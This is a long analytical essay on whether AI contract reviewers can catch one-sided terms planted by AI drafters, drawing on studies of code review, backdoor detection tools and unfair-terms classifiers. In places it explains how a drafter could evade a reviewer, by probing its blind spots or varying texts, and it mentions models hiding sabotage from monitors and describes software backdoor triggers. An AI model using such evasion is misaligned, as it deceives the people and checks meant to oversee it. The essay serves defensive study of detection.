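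One-sided clauses are easy to produce on request, and researchers produce them to improve reviewers. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a model for Japanese law. Its developers took 322 sound clauses, mostly from government model contracts, and added a one-sided problem to each, such as unlimited liability for one party or payment later than 60 days. The problems were of 26 kinds, and each kind came with three points that a good review had to make. Training like this should raise the detection rate for those 26 kinds, but a drafter that knows the list would choose a different kind.

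Researchers have also tested whether a model can hide sabotage from another model that monitors it, and capable models sometimes succeed.

### A drafter that has to guess

The selection argument is strongest when the drafter knows exactly where the reviewer is weak. With ten kinds of place and no idea which is the weak one, the drafter has a one in ten chance of picking it, and the detection rate is back at 83%. If the drafter is right with probability *q*, the reviewer catches

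20% × *q* + 90% × (1 − *q*)

of its planted terms. A drafter that guesses right a quarter of the time faces 72.5%, and one that guesses right half the time faces 55%. So partial knowledge helps it a good deal, but far less than certainty.

A customer can easily make it harder for the drafter to learn what its reviewer misses. The customer can decline to say which reviewer it uses, switch between reviewers, or send back its objections without the full report. This works less well if most customers use the same two or three products, or if different models miss the same terms, because a drafter could then guess what the reviewer would miss without knowing which one it is.

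### Many customers, many reviews

A supplier that puts a planted term in a standard-form contract has to get it past every customer's reviewer. If each review catches the term with probability *d* and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews catches it is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If ten customers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a hidden term, the chance that at least one of them does is 97%, the same as for ten independent readings by one customer. The Australian waste firm JJ Richards had at least 26,000 contracts, and with that many, even a detection rate of one in 1,000 would make discovery practically certain.

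However, the variety of reviewers matters more than the number of customers. If all ten customers use the same model, their reviews are not independent, and in the extreme case the chance that at least one catches the term stays at 30%. If they use three different models whose misses are independent of each other, but each model always gives the same answer, the chance is 66%.

False alarms add up as well. If a reviewer wrongly flags 20% of sound contracts, ten independent reviews would flag about 89% of them at least once. So someone has to check the flags, and a customer who finds a hidden one-sided term has to warn the others, some of whom will already have signed. A consumer group or a regulator could do this, but a business that has just negotiated the clause out of its own contract has little reason to.

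AI drafting could weaken this protection further. A model can reword a contract at almost no cost, so a supplier could send every customer a slightly different text. Each version would then get only one review, as contracts negotiated between two companies already do.

### Terms too obscure to bind

Perhaps a term that is hard enough to notice isn't worth planting, because a court won't enforce it. Article 5 of the European Union directive requires written consumer terms to be in plain, intelligible language. If a term's meaning is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer applies. (This second rule doesn't apply when a consumer organisation challenges a term on behalf of all consumers, since a firm could defend a bad clause by proposing a harmless reading.) Many legal systems also have a general rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The European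 Commission's *Unfair contract terms* explains that unfair terms don't bind consumers at all.

These rules work well against muddled wording, but a planted term can be clear. In the renewal contract, "inflation or 8%, whichever is higher" and the 30-day window each have only one meaning, so a court would have no doubt to resolve in the customer's favour. A consumer could still use the directive to argue that the three clauses together are unfair, but a business customer could not.

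The American rule in section 211(3) of the Restatement fits planted terms better, because it deals with surprise. If the party that wrote a standard form has reason to believe that the other would not have signed had they known about a particular term, that term is not part of the agreement. As written, the rule comes close to banning planted terms, but *The Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 211* (Zacks, 2016) calls the section "a disappointment" that is rarely cited in disputes over standardised contracts. Section 211 also presumes that people who sign a standard contract agree to all its terms, so the customer starts at a disadvantage.

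This rule is also harder to apply when a model wrote the clause and nobody at the supplier read it closely, because it is unclear what the supplier had reason to believe. A court might hold the supplier responsible for what its software writes. It might also decide that a customer whose own AI had read the contract can't claim surprise, but both questions seem open.

Even a good legal argument helps a customer only if they discover the term and think it's worth disputing. The price floor in the renewal contract costs an extra 3,845 over three years, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a lawsuit. Regulators and consumer organisations can act for many consumers at once, but a business usually has to bring its own case.

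Godin suggests that each side's AI write down its interpretation of the agreement and that the parties attach both to the contract, which would make such a case easier. If the supplier's model had written that the customer could leave at any time, the customer could show that statement to a court. But an interpretation can also leave things out, so the customer would have to know to ask what happens if it misses the window.

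## The case that it depends on what the reviewer can check against: evidence from code

In the State Bar of California's example, a lawyer who compares the two drafts of the sale contract can find the change from $2 million to $1 in minutes. A lawyer who has only the second draft must notice that two sections, dozens of pages apart, together make a promise worthless. Some people think that having something to check against matters more than how capable the drafter and the reviewer are. They think a reviewer is reliable when it can check the draft against a reference text or a test, but not when it has to judge the draft alone.

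Code offers the best support for this view. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of a program, so a reviewer can see exactly what changed. The reviewer can also run the program and watch what it does.

### What a backdoor is

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on sudo, a standard tool that lets one computer user run commands as another after entering a password. An attacker adds two lines to sudo's password check so that it always accepts "let_me_in". Anyone who knows the phrase can then take full control of the machine, while the program works normally for everyone else.

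In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon split a backdoor into four parts: a source of input (here the password prompt), a trigger (the secret phrase), a payload (the line that accepts it) and the privileged state that the attacker reaches. An accidental bug can open the same hole, but a backdoor is put there by the developer on purpose, without the user's knowledge. Manufacturers often explain hidden access as leftover debugging code. Thomas and Francillon suggest studying the program's change history or comparing its versions to find out whether the developer intended the access.

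Planted terms can have triggers too. In the renewal contract, the trigger is missing the 30-day window, and until then the customer pays what it expected to pay.

### Finding bugs by reading

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code and describe each as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could try their bugs on a critic model and were asked to make sure it missed each one at least once in three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find. An AI drafter that can test its wording on the customer's reviewer would have the same advantage.

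Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The humans had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code. But the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the humans did, and the models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. People who worked with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and invented fewer problems. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines of a program, which most closely resemble a harm that comes from several clauses.

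Today's models are far better at writing code, but they still miss many errors when they review it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or proposed changes, that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, rejected only 30 of those 55 (55%) at its highest tested effort setting. It also rejected two of the 35 correct patches (6%).

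These reviewers could run the program and write their own tests. But they didn't have the official fix or the stricter tests, so they had to work out for themselves what the program should do in unusual cases. Being able to run code therefore doesn't help much unless the reviewer also knows what to test for.

The 55% may be too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI coder judged that the original request didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The errors were also ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

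One result suggests that ten cheap readings would catch little that a single reading misses. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again, every verdict matched the original. With so few repeats, up to about 16% of verdicts could still vary between readings, but even then the readings would be far from independent.

Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from its training. When memory was decisive in a review, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Those patches may have been harder to judge, but a reviewer that relies on a remembered version could also miss how the text in front of it differs, just as a contract reviewer might assume a contract contains the usual terms.

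### Finding backdoors by reading

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark in which the researchers put backdoors into real programs and gave AI models only the compiled versions. Compiled programs contain instructions for the processor, without the names and structure that make the original code readable. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, although the researchers thought a skilled human could spot the backdoors relatively easily. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

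One of the misses resembles overlooking a planted term because it looks like a standard clause. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that manages addresses on a network, so that it would carry out any command that arrived in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the exact spot in the code, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. A contract reviewer could find an automatic renewal clause, recognise it as a common one and fail to check how long the renewal lasts.

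In a few tasks the models received three programs and had to decide which contained a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues expected this to be easier, but it wasn't. This is weak evidence against the view that comparison makes detection reliable, because nobody had told the models which program was clean, so they had no trusted version to compare with.

A later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and a version of GPT-5.2 at 46% with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a perfect record on the clean programs doesn't prove much. The ranked models are several releases old, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

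### AI code review in daily use

AI code review is already routine, as the title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* suggests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's proposed code changes received substantive comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterward. Anthropic also reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of the review tool CodeRabbit, found that developers accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's reviews and rejected 56.3%.

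None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers missed. Even an accepted comment is weak evidence of a fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved, and notes that closing a comment doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem.

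The software company Datadog uses a language model to scan every proposed change to its code for malicious content. The scanner caught all the malicious changes in a dataset of known attacks on npm, a large public library of shared code, and Datadog reports that it has since flagged real attacks too. This is much better than the BinaryAudit results, but the scanner's task is easier. Its input is readable code with the new lines identified, and the attacks in the dataset had already been discovered.

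### Lily: running two versions and comparing them

A list of changed lines is less useful when the list is very long. Two releases of the programming language PHP can differ by more than two million lines. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe Lily, a tool that compares what two versions of a program do. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from tests of earlier versions. For each input it records the kinds of system calls the program makes, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program and so on. This gives a set of normal patterns.
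2. For ten minutes, a program called a fuzzer feeds the new version large numbers of randomly altered inputs, and keeps those that reach parts of the code that earlier inputs didn't.
3. If one of these inputs produces a pattern outside the normal set, Lily tries the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that pattern.
4. Lily then traces which of the changed lines the input passed through and which led to the unusual system calls, and reports those lines.

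In 2011, for example, attackers replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with one that gave remote control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". When the fuzzer eventually tries such a username, the program opens a network connection and starts a command shell, which the previous release does not do. Lily's report narrows 1,407 changed lines to seven.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs. They used 13 backdoored and 432 safe commits (single saved changes), as well as 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases. Because fuzzing is random, they ran each test 20 times.

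| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% (233 of 260 runs) | 83% (828 of 1,000 runs) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% (17 of 8,640 runs) | 4.3% (43 of 1,000 runs) |
| False-alarm rate if Lily flags all behaviour the old version lacked | 10% | 58% |
| False-alarm rate if Lily flags all behaviour outside the normal patterns | 14% | 20% |

Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. Two releases of one sound library accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. The reports averaged 12 lines or fewer for every program, even PHP, which had two million changed lines, and always included code that revealed the backdoor.

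If one commit in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about 31% of alarms would be correct at Lily's detection and false-alarm rates for commits, compared with 0.3% at Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates on BinaryAudit. The comparison is unfair to Gemini, which had neither readable code nor an earlier version to check against, but it illustrates how much a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare.

ROSA, an earlier tool from the same team, is a fairer comparison for Lily because it also runs programs and monitors their system calls, but without an earlier version of the program to check against. It found all 17 backdoors in a benchmark that includes the 13 used for Lily. On average, it took an hour and a half and left seven suspicious behaviours for a person to check. Since ROSA could find the backdoors without an earlier version, having one mostly saved time and removed false alarms.

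Ten of the 13 backdoors used to test Lily were synthetic, and none was designed to get past it. An attacker who knew about the tool could hide a backdoor in code the fuzzer rarely reaches. In a sample of commits, it reached only about 32% of the lines on average. An attacker could also plant misleading inputs among the saved ones to make the backdoor's behaviour look normal. When Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised the false alarm rate to about 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

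### The same reviewer with better evidence

If the reference matters more than the reviewer, giving a weak reviewer a solid reference should make it reliable. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They had six older or smaller models judge patches by GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and varied the evidence the reviewers saw.

Most of the faulty patches left something out. In one, GPT-5.4 was supposed to make a function accept only true or false. Its check looks right but still accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to true. The smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1 8B, saw only the patches and accepted all nine such omissions in an initial set.

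The researchers then gave the reviewers organised but unchecked notes on what the task required and what might be missing. On 122 further patches, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty ones with these notes but also rejected 62% of the good ones. Given the official test results instead, it judged all 122 correctly. With the same change, Llama's detection rate rose from 70% to 98% and its false-alarm rate fell from 75% to zero. Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures.

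This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the official tests were also used to determine which patches were faulty, so the reviewers more or less had the answer. Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound. They also tried a system that has to produce its own tests. It caught 76% of the faulty patches but rejected 66% of the good ones, mostly because the automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 cases and a weak model had to judge the rest.

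The generated tests were much better at showing that a patch was bad than that it was good. Patches that failed a test were faulty 82% of the time, while those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. So a good reference can make even a weak reviewer reliable, but someone has to supply it, and for new work that may be the hardest part.

### What this would look like for a contract

A term sheet is the contract equivalent of a program's specification. It is a short list of the main points the parties agreed on before anyone drafted the contract. Suppose the term sheet for the renewal contract lists "10,000 a year, one-year terms, price rises with inflation". A reviewer with this term sheet can immediately see that the three-year renewal and the 8% floor contradict it. But the term sheet doesn't cover who may leave early, so the supplier's one-sided exit doesn't contradict it. A drafter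 with the same term sheet can plant its terms in the subjects left open.

A longer checklist would help. Guo and colleagues made 15 patches, each by removing one piece of logic from a correct solution. Llama caught 7% of these omissions unaided and all of them once its notes named the missing piece. A customer could similarly give its reviewer a list of protections that every contract should contain, such as a right to leave and a cap on price rises.

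Lawyers already compare versions with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change from the previous draft. A redline would expose the $1 in the California example, provided the reviewer made its own instead of relying on the seller's. But a redline also flags harmless edits. Lily would have raised false alarms on 58% of safe releases if it had flagged everything new, and after a month of negotiation most clauses in a contract may be new.

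Instead of running tests, a reviewer can work out what each side would pay or could do in particular situations. If the customer gives notice in time, the renewal contract costs 10,000 and ends, as expected. If the customer forgets and inflation is 2%, it owes 35,061 over the next three years, whereas the term sheet suggests one more year at 10,200. The reviewer can notice that difference without finding any of the three clauses suspicious.

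A model could try many such scenarios, as a fuzzer tries many inputs. Five inflation rates, three changes in the market price, notice given or missed, and an early exit by the supplier or none make 60 combinations. The reviewer could run all 60 on both the new draft and an older contract, and report only those where the customer ends up worse off under the new draft. The long renewal and the price floor cost the customer nothing in the 30 combinations where it gives notice on time, so a test set that assumes timely notice would miss the trap.

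### Where the parallel breaks

Unlike a program, a contract can't be run. A computer executes code as written, even if every reviewer has misunderstood it. A model that works through a payment scenario has to interpret the contract first, and if it misreads the renewal as lasting one year, its calculation will repeat the mistake and the contract will seem fine. A spreadsheet can do the sums, but someone still has to translate the clauses into formulas. Some clauses can't be translated this way, such as the waste firm JJ Richards' open-ended right to raise its prices, which gives a reviewer no number to test.

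A contract's effect also depends on courts. The same price clause may bind a business but not a consumer. A reviewer can calculate what the customer would owe if a court enforced every word, which is probably the right assumption for a business customer. But when the wording is vague, the outcome may depend on how a judge interprets it years later.

Lily also benefits because a program can affect the outside world only through system calls, so Kokkonis and colleagues can watch those and ignore the rest. A contract has no equivalent. It can harm a customer through the price, a limit on liability, a claim to the customer's data or a missing right, and payment scenarios cover only the price well.

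First drafts may be the biggest gap in checking by comparison. Lily can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version, and its developers recommend checking a program with ROSA before relying on Lily. A customer who receives a supplier's first draft has no earlier version, and must compare it with a term sheet, a model contract or its own past deals instead. A customer renewing with the same supplier may also learn little from comparing this year's contract with last year's, because the comparison won't show the 8% floor if it was already there.

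## Do systems that know familiar unfair clauses recognise unfamiliar ones?

Without a reference text, a reviewer can only judge whether a clause is unfair from what it has learned from examples, such as clauses labelled by lawyers or a language model's training text. Optimists expect a reviewer that has seen many one-sided clauses to recognise new ones, while pessimists expect a drafter to pick a clause that doesn't resemble the examples.

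For almost a decade, researchers have measured how well programs find familiar kinds of unfair clause, but they have much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

### How an unfair-terms classifier learns

An unfair-terms classifier learns from clauses that lawyers have labelled, then searches new contracts and marks the clauses that may be legally unfair. The best known is CLAUDETTE, which Lippi and colleagues trained on the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Facebook, Netflix and Uber.

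Lawyers first searched the contracts for eight kinds of clause. Three let the provider unilaterally change the terms or the service, end the contract, or delete the user's content. Another three deal with disputes by sending the user to a distant court, applying a foreign law, or requiring arbitration. Of the last two, one limits the provider's liability and the other binds people to the contract merely because they use the service.

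The lawyers used written rules to grade each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. For example, a clause that lets the provider close an account for stated reasons is potentially unfair, and one that lets it do so at any time for no reason is clearly unfair. Neighbouring sentences can get opposite grades. Dropbox's terms sent all disputes to courts in San Francisco, which the lawyers graded clearly unfair. The next sentence exempted people whose country lets them sue at home, which the lawyers graded clearly fair.

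CLAUDETTE splits a contract into sentences and predicts whether each one contains a potentially or clearly unfair clause. The 50 contracts had 9,414 sentences, excluding very short fragments, and 1,032 of them (11%) contained such a clause. The program represents a sentence mainly by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and learns how strongly each indicates an unfair clause. The best version combines five classifiers and flags a sentence if at least three of them do. Lippi and colleagues tested the program on each contract after training it on the other 49.

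The program caught 80% of the unfair sentences, and 83% of the sentences it flagged were unfair. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the fair sentences and raised roughly 20 flags per contract. This is impressive for a method that relies mostly on which words occur. A version that compared the grammatical structure of sentences did worse.

### New wording and new industries

The word pairs that best separated unfair sentences from fair ones included "any time", "sole discretion", "reserves the" and "we may". Lippi and colleagues found that these pairs were common across different kinds of unfair clause and service. This gives the optimists some support, because CLAUDETTE might well flag a ninth kind of unfair clause that gave the supplier "sole discretion", even if no lawyer had labelled one like it.

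The renewal contract shows how little this would help against a careful drafter. The supplier's right to end the contract "at any time on 30 days' notice" contains one of the published pairs, but the supplier can delete "at any time" and still leave whenever it likes. The three-year renewal and the 8% price floor contain none of the pairs. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as matching contract language with "a fixed set of legal categories", and neither clause fits any of the eight. CLAUDETTE weighs many more words than the published ones, so it could still flag these clauses, but nothing in particular suggests it would.

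In *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021) tested how well the classifier recognises the same categories of clause when the wording changes. They extended the collection to 142 contracts and added a ninth category, for clauses that make the privacy policy part of the contract. For each of four industries (finance, games, health and travel), they trained the classifier without that industry's contracts and then tested it on them.

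The detection rate ranged from 74% in finance to 85% in games, and precision from 60% in travel to 69% in finance. A similar single classifier from 2018, trained on contracts from every kind of service, had a detection rate of 83% and a precision of 73%. So the classifier did somewhat worse on a new industry but was still useful. It did worse on some types of clause than the averages suggest. It found only 63% of the clauses limiting liability in travel contracts and 38% of the privacy clauses in finance contracts, although there were only about eight of those privacy clauses.

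Some of the misses came from small differences in wording. The health app Ava reserved the right to "terminate the license" immediately, and CLAUDETTE missed the clause, probably because most contracts say "terminate the contract". CLAUDETTE also missed a sentence in which Hexoskin, a maker of health-tracking clothing, disclaimed responsibility for health problems caused by training programmes.

CLAUDETTE also flagged some fair clauses. One, in a money-transfer company's terms, made customers liable for "the first 50 EUR" of certain unauthorised payments. This protects customers, because European law limits their losses on such payments to 50 euros. CLAUDETTE flagged the clause because it sounds like those in which companies limit their own liability.

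Nobody at Ava was trying to fool a classifier. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) cites later work in which researchers deliberately attacked such classifiers and found them highly sensitive to changes in phrasing. So a drafter that tried to evade this type of classifier could probably do so easily.

### Adding the lawyers' reasons

Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, tried to teach a classifier why clauses are unfair as well as which ones are. They doubled the collection to 100 contracts and focused on the five hardest categories: limits on liability, deletion of content, termination, changes to the terms, and arbitration. Of the 21,063 sentences, the lawyers marked 2,346 (11.1%) as potentially or clearly unfair.

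The lawyers also wrote down every reason they could find for calling a clause in these categories unfair. For example, a termination clause may be unfair because it doesn't state the grounds for termination. Ruggeri and colleagues stored these reasons in the neural network's memory. The network compares each clause with the stored reasons, gives more weight to those that seem relevant, and uses them to classify the clause as fair or unfair. The reasons it relied on also serve as an explanation for the user.

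The new classifiers matched or beat the older kinds in all five categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They were better at picking the right reasons when the training data also showed which reasons applied to which clause.

This partly helps a reviewer explain the harm. But all the stored reasons belong to the five categories, so they help little with a clause that is unfair for a reason nobody wrote down. They are also general, so a customer may learn that a termination clause gives no grounds, but not that this supplier could use it to leave the contract as soon as market prices rise.

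### What language models changed

Language models don't need labelled clauses. A user can describe a new kind of unfair term in a sentence and ask the model to look for it, so these models should be much better than CLAUDETTE at recognising unfamiliar terms.

The first results were poor. *Are LLM-based methods good enough for detecting unfair terms of service?* (Frasheri, Bakhtiarnia and colleagues, 2024) tested several chatbots with the same 12 questions about the privacy policies of popular websites. ChatGPT4 did best, but all the models did only slightly better than chance. These results are now mostly of historical interest because every model tested is long out of date.

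A year later, in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful comparison on the 142 contracts. Several of the researchers, who were at the University of Bologna and elsewhere, had worked on CLAUDETTE. They tested seven language models against eight classifiers trained on labelled clauses. They scored each system by F1, which is high only when detection rate and precision are both high, and averaged it over the nine categories and the fair sentences.

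The best trained classifier, a version of LegalBERT (a small language model built for legal text), scored 78%. The best general model, Qwen-32B, scored 72% when the researchers first asked whether a clause was about, say, arbitration and, if it was, then asked whether it was unfair. It scored only 49% when they gave it all nine definitions at once. In early trials, the models had called clauses unfair even when the clauses had nothing to do with any of the categories.

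Panarelli and colleagues also describe a harm that comes from two clauses together. In the terms of the art website DeviantArt, one clause binds anyone who uses the service, and another makes the privacy policy part of the terms, so people accept the data rules just by visiting. Panarelli and colleagues expect small models to struggle with such cases, but the small model LegalBERT scored 67% on privacy clauses, about the same as Qwen-32B's 69%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle combinations, because the category also contains many clauses that are unfair on their own.

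All seven models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to run on two ordinary graphics cards. The larger models seemed to do better, and today's leading models are far more capable than any of the seven.

Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, tested larger commercial models on the original CLAUDETTE sentences and compared them with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained on the labelled clauses. BERT's detection rate and precision were both 89%. The five OpenAI models, which received only instructions, had detection rates of 89% to 92% but precisions of 29% to 43%. Juttu and colleagues concluded that training on labelled clauses gives the best results.

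But their comparison is misleading. They trained and tested BERT on a set in which half the clauses were unfair, whereas the results for the OpenAI models are consistent only if about 11% of the clauses in their test were unfair. Precision depends on this base rate, so the table shows what BERT's precision would be at 11%, calculated from the published figures.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Published precision | Precision if 11% of clauses are unfair |
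|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled clauses | 89% | about 11% | 89% | about 50% |
| o3-mini, instructions only | 91% | about 15% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 89% | about 26% | 29% | 29% |

Most of BERT's lead over o3-mini disappears. So by early 2025, a general model with no special training was nearly as good as a classifier trained for this task. All of these OpenAI models are now outdated, and current ones would probably raise fewer false alarms.

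That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models can recognise unfamiliar terms. The instructions listed the kinds of unfairness to look for, including limits on liability and one-sided changes to the terms. The labelled sentences have also been on the internet for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Even *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a broader test of legal reasoning with 162 tasks, uses CLAUDETTE's eight categories for its task on unfair terms.

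### Rare clauses in business contracts

Contracts between businesses contain a wider range of clauses than website terms do. *ContractEval* uses 102 contracts that American companies filed with the financial regulator. Its 4,128 questions cover 41 kinds of clause, and for about 70% of them the right answer is that the contract has no such clause.

The best of the 19 models and variants, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 of 64%. It scored around 90% on easy subjects, such as which state's law governs the contract, but close to zero on a few rare or subtle ones, including unlimited liability, joint ownership of inventions, and the notice period for stopping a renewal. The 30-day window in the renewal contract is this kind of notice period, so a customer who asked this model specifically about the deadline could easily have received an incomplete answer.

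Some of the near-zero scores may come from models that found the right place but quoted too little of it, because the scoring rule counts an answer as a miss unless it includes the whole passage that the lawyers marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that there was no relevant clause only 1% of the time, yet its F1 was 50%. These models date from around mid-2025, and newer ones surely do better.

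Turning on the "thinking" mode of the open Qwen3 models, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, lowered F1 for most versions. The researchers suspect the models overcomplicated a simple task. The mode might be more useful for judging whether a clause is a trap, which requires more thought than finding the clause.

### Training a reviewer on planted problems

If reviewers struggle because they learn from terms that companies used openly, an obvious remedy is to train them on planted ones. *XLaw-JP-27B*, by Andrew Shin of Keio University, comes closest to testing this. Shin used the 322 altered clauses, which cover 26 kinds of planted problem, to try to improve how well a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviews contracts.

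The model first checked whether each altered clause really contained the problem, and 897 of 1,094 passed. It then reviewed the altered clauses using the relevant statutes and a private note of the points it had to make. Shin trained the model on the 373 reviews that made every point, along with some of its correct answers to bar-exam questions and other contract reviews.

The test used 93 different clauses from model contracts that Japanese government bodies publish for startups. The AI reviewer acted as the startup's lawyer. It read a description of the deal and one clause from the other side, then listed the risks, suggested points to negotiate and rewrote the clause. Its score was the share of items it covered on a checklist taken from the official commentary, which a committee supervised by lawyers had written.

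| | Share of checklist points covered |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.240 |
| After training that included planted problems | 0.242 |
| After a second, larger round | 0.240 |
| Untrained, with relevant statutes supplied | 0.270 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.475 |

Training on planted problems made almost no difference. One test clause, from a trademark licence, requires the company using the mark to "endeavour" to comply with trademark law. According to the commentary, if this company misuses the mark, anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled, so the owner could lose the trademark. Claude Opus 5.5 identified this risk, but the trained model missed it and instead flagged missing royalties and an unclear scope, which are possible objections to many licences.

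Shin explains that the planted problems were general, such as unlimited liability or late payment, while the checklists emphasise consequences for startups in particular, such as a clause that could hinder a sale of the company or a stock exchange listing. Learning to spot the general problems didn't teach the model to recognise the ones particular to startups.

This is plausible, but the second round of training is evidence against it. That round used 557 reviews and covered 34 kinds of problem, including some specific to startups and intellectual property, yet the score didn't improve. Perhaps the model's own reviews weren't good enough to learn from. Shin thinks progress will probably require reviews by experts or by a stronger model.

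Training on the planted problems may have helped a little. Shin had first trained the model without them, which lowered its score to 0.220. Adding them brought the score back to about where it started. On 93 clauses, a difference that small could easily be chance.

Shin reports no score for the 26 planted kinds themselves, so we can't tell whether the model learned to find them but the training failed to transfer, or whether it never learned to find them at all. In the second case, the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar terms. Another limitation is that the experiment tests whether practice on planted problems helps with the concerns that lawyers raise about published model clauses, whereas a customer mainly needs to know whether a reviewer that is good at ordinary clauses will also catch planted ones.

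Claude Opus 5.5's score may be too high because Opus condensed the commentary into the checklists and graded all the answers, including its own. Its lead is still wide, and more capable models probably do identify more of these risks. But even Opus covered less than half the points on its own checklist. The checklists also include background and negotiating advice, so this result doesn't show what share of traps Opus would miss.

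The small model did best when it was given the relevant statutes and no extra training. The gain is too small to prove anything, but it is what one would expect if a reference text helps more than training.

### What the labels leave out

The clauses in CLAUDETTE's collection all come from companies that had little reason to disguise them, since hardly anybody reads terms of service. A program with a high detection rate on this collection can find known kinds of clauses in their usual form, but it may not be able to judge whether a clause is fair.

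A program could match most of the lawyers' labels by recognising a sentence's subject, without judging whether its terms were fair. In the 142 contracts that Panarelli and colleagues used, 3,556 sentences concerned one of the nine subjects, and the lawyers marked 3,049 of them as unfair. A program that flagged every sentence on those subjects would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 86%. All 624 termination clauses and all 506 clauses about changes to the terms were unfair under the lawyers' rules, so a program would not need to learn what distinguishes fair from unfair clauses on either subject.

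A planted term, by contrast, could concern a subject on which most clauses are harmless. Nearly every service contract has clauses on renewal and price changes, and a reviewer that flagged them all would be tiresome. The harm in the renewal contract comes from specifying three years instead of one, and "whichever is higher" instead of "whichever is lower". A reviewer needs to weigh such details, and a test based on subjects barely measures whether it can.

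The labels also depend on what the lawyers noticed. If a company hid an unfair term so well that the lawyers missed it, they would have labelled it fair, and a program that flagged it would be penalised for a false alarm. So these collections can't test whether a program notices what trained lawyers overlook, as the optimists hope it will. They also can't test whether a program notices missing protections, because the lawyers could label only sentences that were in the text.

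Finally, some terms harm only a particular client. Suppose two companies sign the renewal contract and both miss the window. The first was going to keep the service anyway, so it loses only the extra 3,845 from the price floor. The second plans to close its office six months into the renewal. It will owe 35,061 for about 5,400 worth of service, wasting nearly 30,000. No single label on the renewal clause could be right for both companies.

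A reviewer can take this into account only if it has information about the client's plans and can use it. Shin's test described the startup's situation, but the small model still gave mostly generic advice. A stronger model would probably do better. The customer has an advantage because it can tell its reviewer about plans that it keeps from the supplier. But if the supplier's salesperson has heard about the office closing, the supplier can tell its drafter, and the customer may not think to tell its reviewer.

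## How many deliberately inserted flaws do models find in documents?

CLAUDETTE's labels depend on what the lawyers noticed. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inserting flaws into a document and checking whether a model finds them. The answer key is then complete, at least for the inserted flaws.

Researchers have tested whether models can find flaws deliberately inserted into contracts and, more thoroughly, into scientific papers. The models' detection rates range from almost zero to over 90%, but one of the highest rates is little evidence that a model can find flaws.

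### Thousands of altered contracts

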